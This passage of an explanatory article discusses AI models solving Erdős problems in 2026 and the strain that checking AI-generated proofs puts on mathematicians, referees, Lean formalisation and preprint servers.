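| Conjecture | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 |
| #126 | 4 of 4 |
| #1 | 2 of 4 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 |
| #571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 |

The model solved all but a few conjectures either nearly every time or never. #1196 was apparently in the first group for GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved it in eight of ten repeat runs. So someone like Price would probably do better to try many problems once each than one problem many times, at least until the easy ones run out. Repeated attempts can solve more problems, but they are expensive. Epoch AI's official run cost about $20,000, while all its attempts together cost over $220,000 and solved three more conjectures.

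### Who checks the proofs

Soon after #1196 was solved, Tao wrote that people were producing proofs faster than anyone could verify or digest them. Bloom's site had nearly twenty claimed full or partial solutions waiting for assessment, more than ever before. Tao said the backlog began with the release of GPT-5.5 and the publicity about #1196, so Price's success probably added to it.

A subscriber can get a plausible proof in an hour at no extra cost, but checking it may take a reader much longer. Lichtman, who knew #1196 better than almost anyone, needed about an hour to check its proof. Lauren Williams, a mathematician at Harvard, told Castelvecchi that finding a mistake in a convincing AI-written proof takes a lot of time, and that journal editors have "horror stories".

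First Proof, a test built on problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published, gives some idea of how much work it takes to check AI solutions. In its second round, four AI systems produced 39 solutions to ten problems. Thirty experts refereed them, with two or three for each solution, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. That amounts to between 78 and 117 reports. Seven of the problems received at least one passing solution.

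#### Rules and limits

In response, Bloom's site added guidance on making AI-generated proofs more credible. The site can list a submitted proof under a problem, but the problem's official status doesn't change until the proof is accepted. This keeps the catalogue reliable but doesn't reduce the reading needed to check proofs.

Even with a Lean proof, someone still has to compare what it proves with what Erdős asked. In July a hobbyist used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to produce a large batch of Lean proofs for Erdős problems. He soon withdrew two of them. Lean had accepted both, but readers found one report confusing and pointed out that the other solved only part of its problem.

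On 1 October 2026, arXiv, the preprint server where mathematicians post papers before publication, began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. The cap restrains people who submit in bulk, but it doesn't reduce submissions from a large number of people who each submit one paper.

Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) mentioned the cap and OpenAI's "preprint dump" in the same headline. OpenAI had posted its 722 manuscripts on GitHub, a code-sharing site where the cap does not apply. At two a month, a single submitter would have needed 30 years to post them all.

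The people who would do the checking are also using AI more. The share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged AI rose from 4 per cent in April to 25 per cent in August, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, and 6 per cent credited it with a substantial part of the research. Rules that single out AI-assisted work would therefore affect many professionals as well as amateurs.

#### What Lean can take over

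Computer checking of proofs has improved quickly. In May, Castelvecchi described #1196 as one of the rare AI solutions that software could formalise and certify automatically. By October, 42 per cent of the results in OpenAI's release came with a complete Lean proof. Three manuscripts were withdrawn after a day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. OpenAI repaired 14 others, which Leech and his colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

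An expert can still have a lot to do after a proof is certified. Bloom wrote informal explanations of all five of GPT-6 Astra's solutions for his site. To understand the disproof of #1, he had to restate it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural than the model's matrices. He and Adamczewski call these explanations placeholders until human experts write proper papers.

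Physics World reports that David Bessis, a former mathematician who now writes about the subject, thinks mathematics loses something when only Lean checks a proof and no one reads it, because people may learn little from a proof they can't follow. François Charton of the startup AxiomMath replied that software can also translate a Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics. Barreto and Sothanaphan had done this with #728 in January. But the Lean file for #1196 added little to anyone's understanding, because Lichtman, Tao and others had worked out the idea from the model's text.

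Experts also have to trace where a result came from. The Decoder reports that Bloom praised the cycle double cover proof but criticised its lack of citations. The complaints became sharper in August, as the title of Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) indicates. OpenAI answered that it took responsibility for the correctness of its results and met the standards expected of human mathematicians, and it promised small updates to the paper. The mathematician Fournier-Facio said that a company taking part in high-level research should meet the same academic standards as everyone else.

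#### Amateurs and experts

Bloom was surprised that, until OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture on 20 May, most new results on Erdős problems came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models rather than from company laboratories. Wouter van Doorn, who has a day job at a customer service company, told Quanta Magazine that Bloom's site had changed his life. He used to work on mathematics alone, but now people write to him to propose collaborations.

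The same article also reports that Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying because he sees no point now that AI can solve them. Tao, it says, has stepped back from the site's community to get his own work done. If the experts who can judge a proof lose interest or run out of time, an amateur's correct solution may have to wait for review along with the incorrect ones.

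Price's case complicates the argument for both sides. He could not verify his own results either, but Barreto screened them before asking for anyone else's time. Other people spent a modest amount of time on them, and several got a paper out of it. That arrangement depends on having a friend like Barreto and would not work for hundreds of submissions a month.

After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI, objecting that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, mocked the sentence by imagining Hardy saying the same to Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician who sent him unexpected results by post. The comparison fits Price better than it fits OpenAI, because Ramanujan sent a few letters, while OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. Aaronson does agree that mathematicians should press AI companies to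 behave better. He also wants to keep human understanding central, because he thinks the new ideas would lead to further results if the relevant experts understood them.

*OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". The release also changed which problems are worth trying for amateurs. A stronger model than any they can subscribe to has now failed to solve more than 3,600 of the problems OpenAI posed, so a short prompt is unlikely to solve many of those. People still need to explain and simplify the hundreds of finished proofs, as van Doorn does with the ideas he gets from ChatGPT, but Price would find that harder than prompting.
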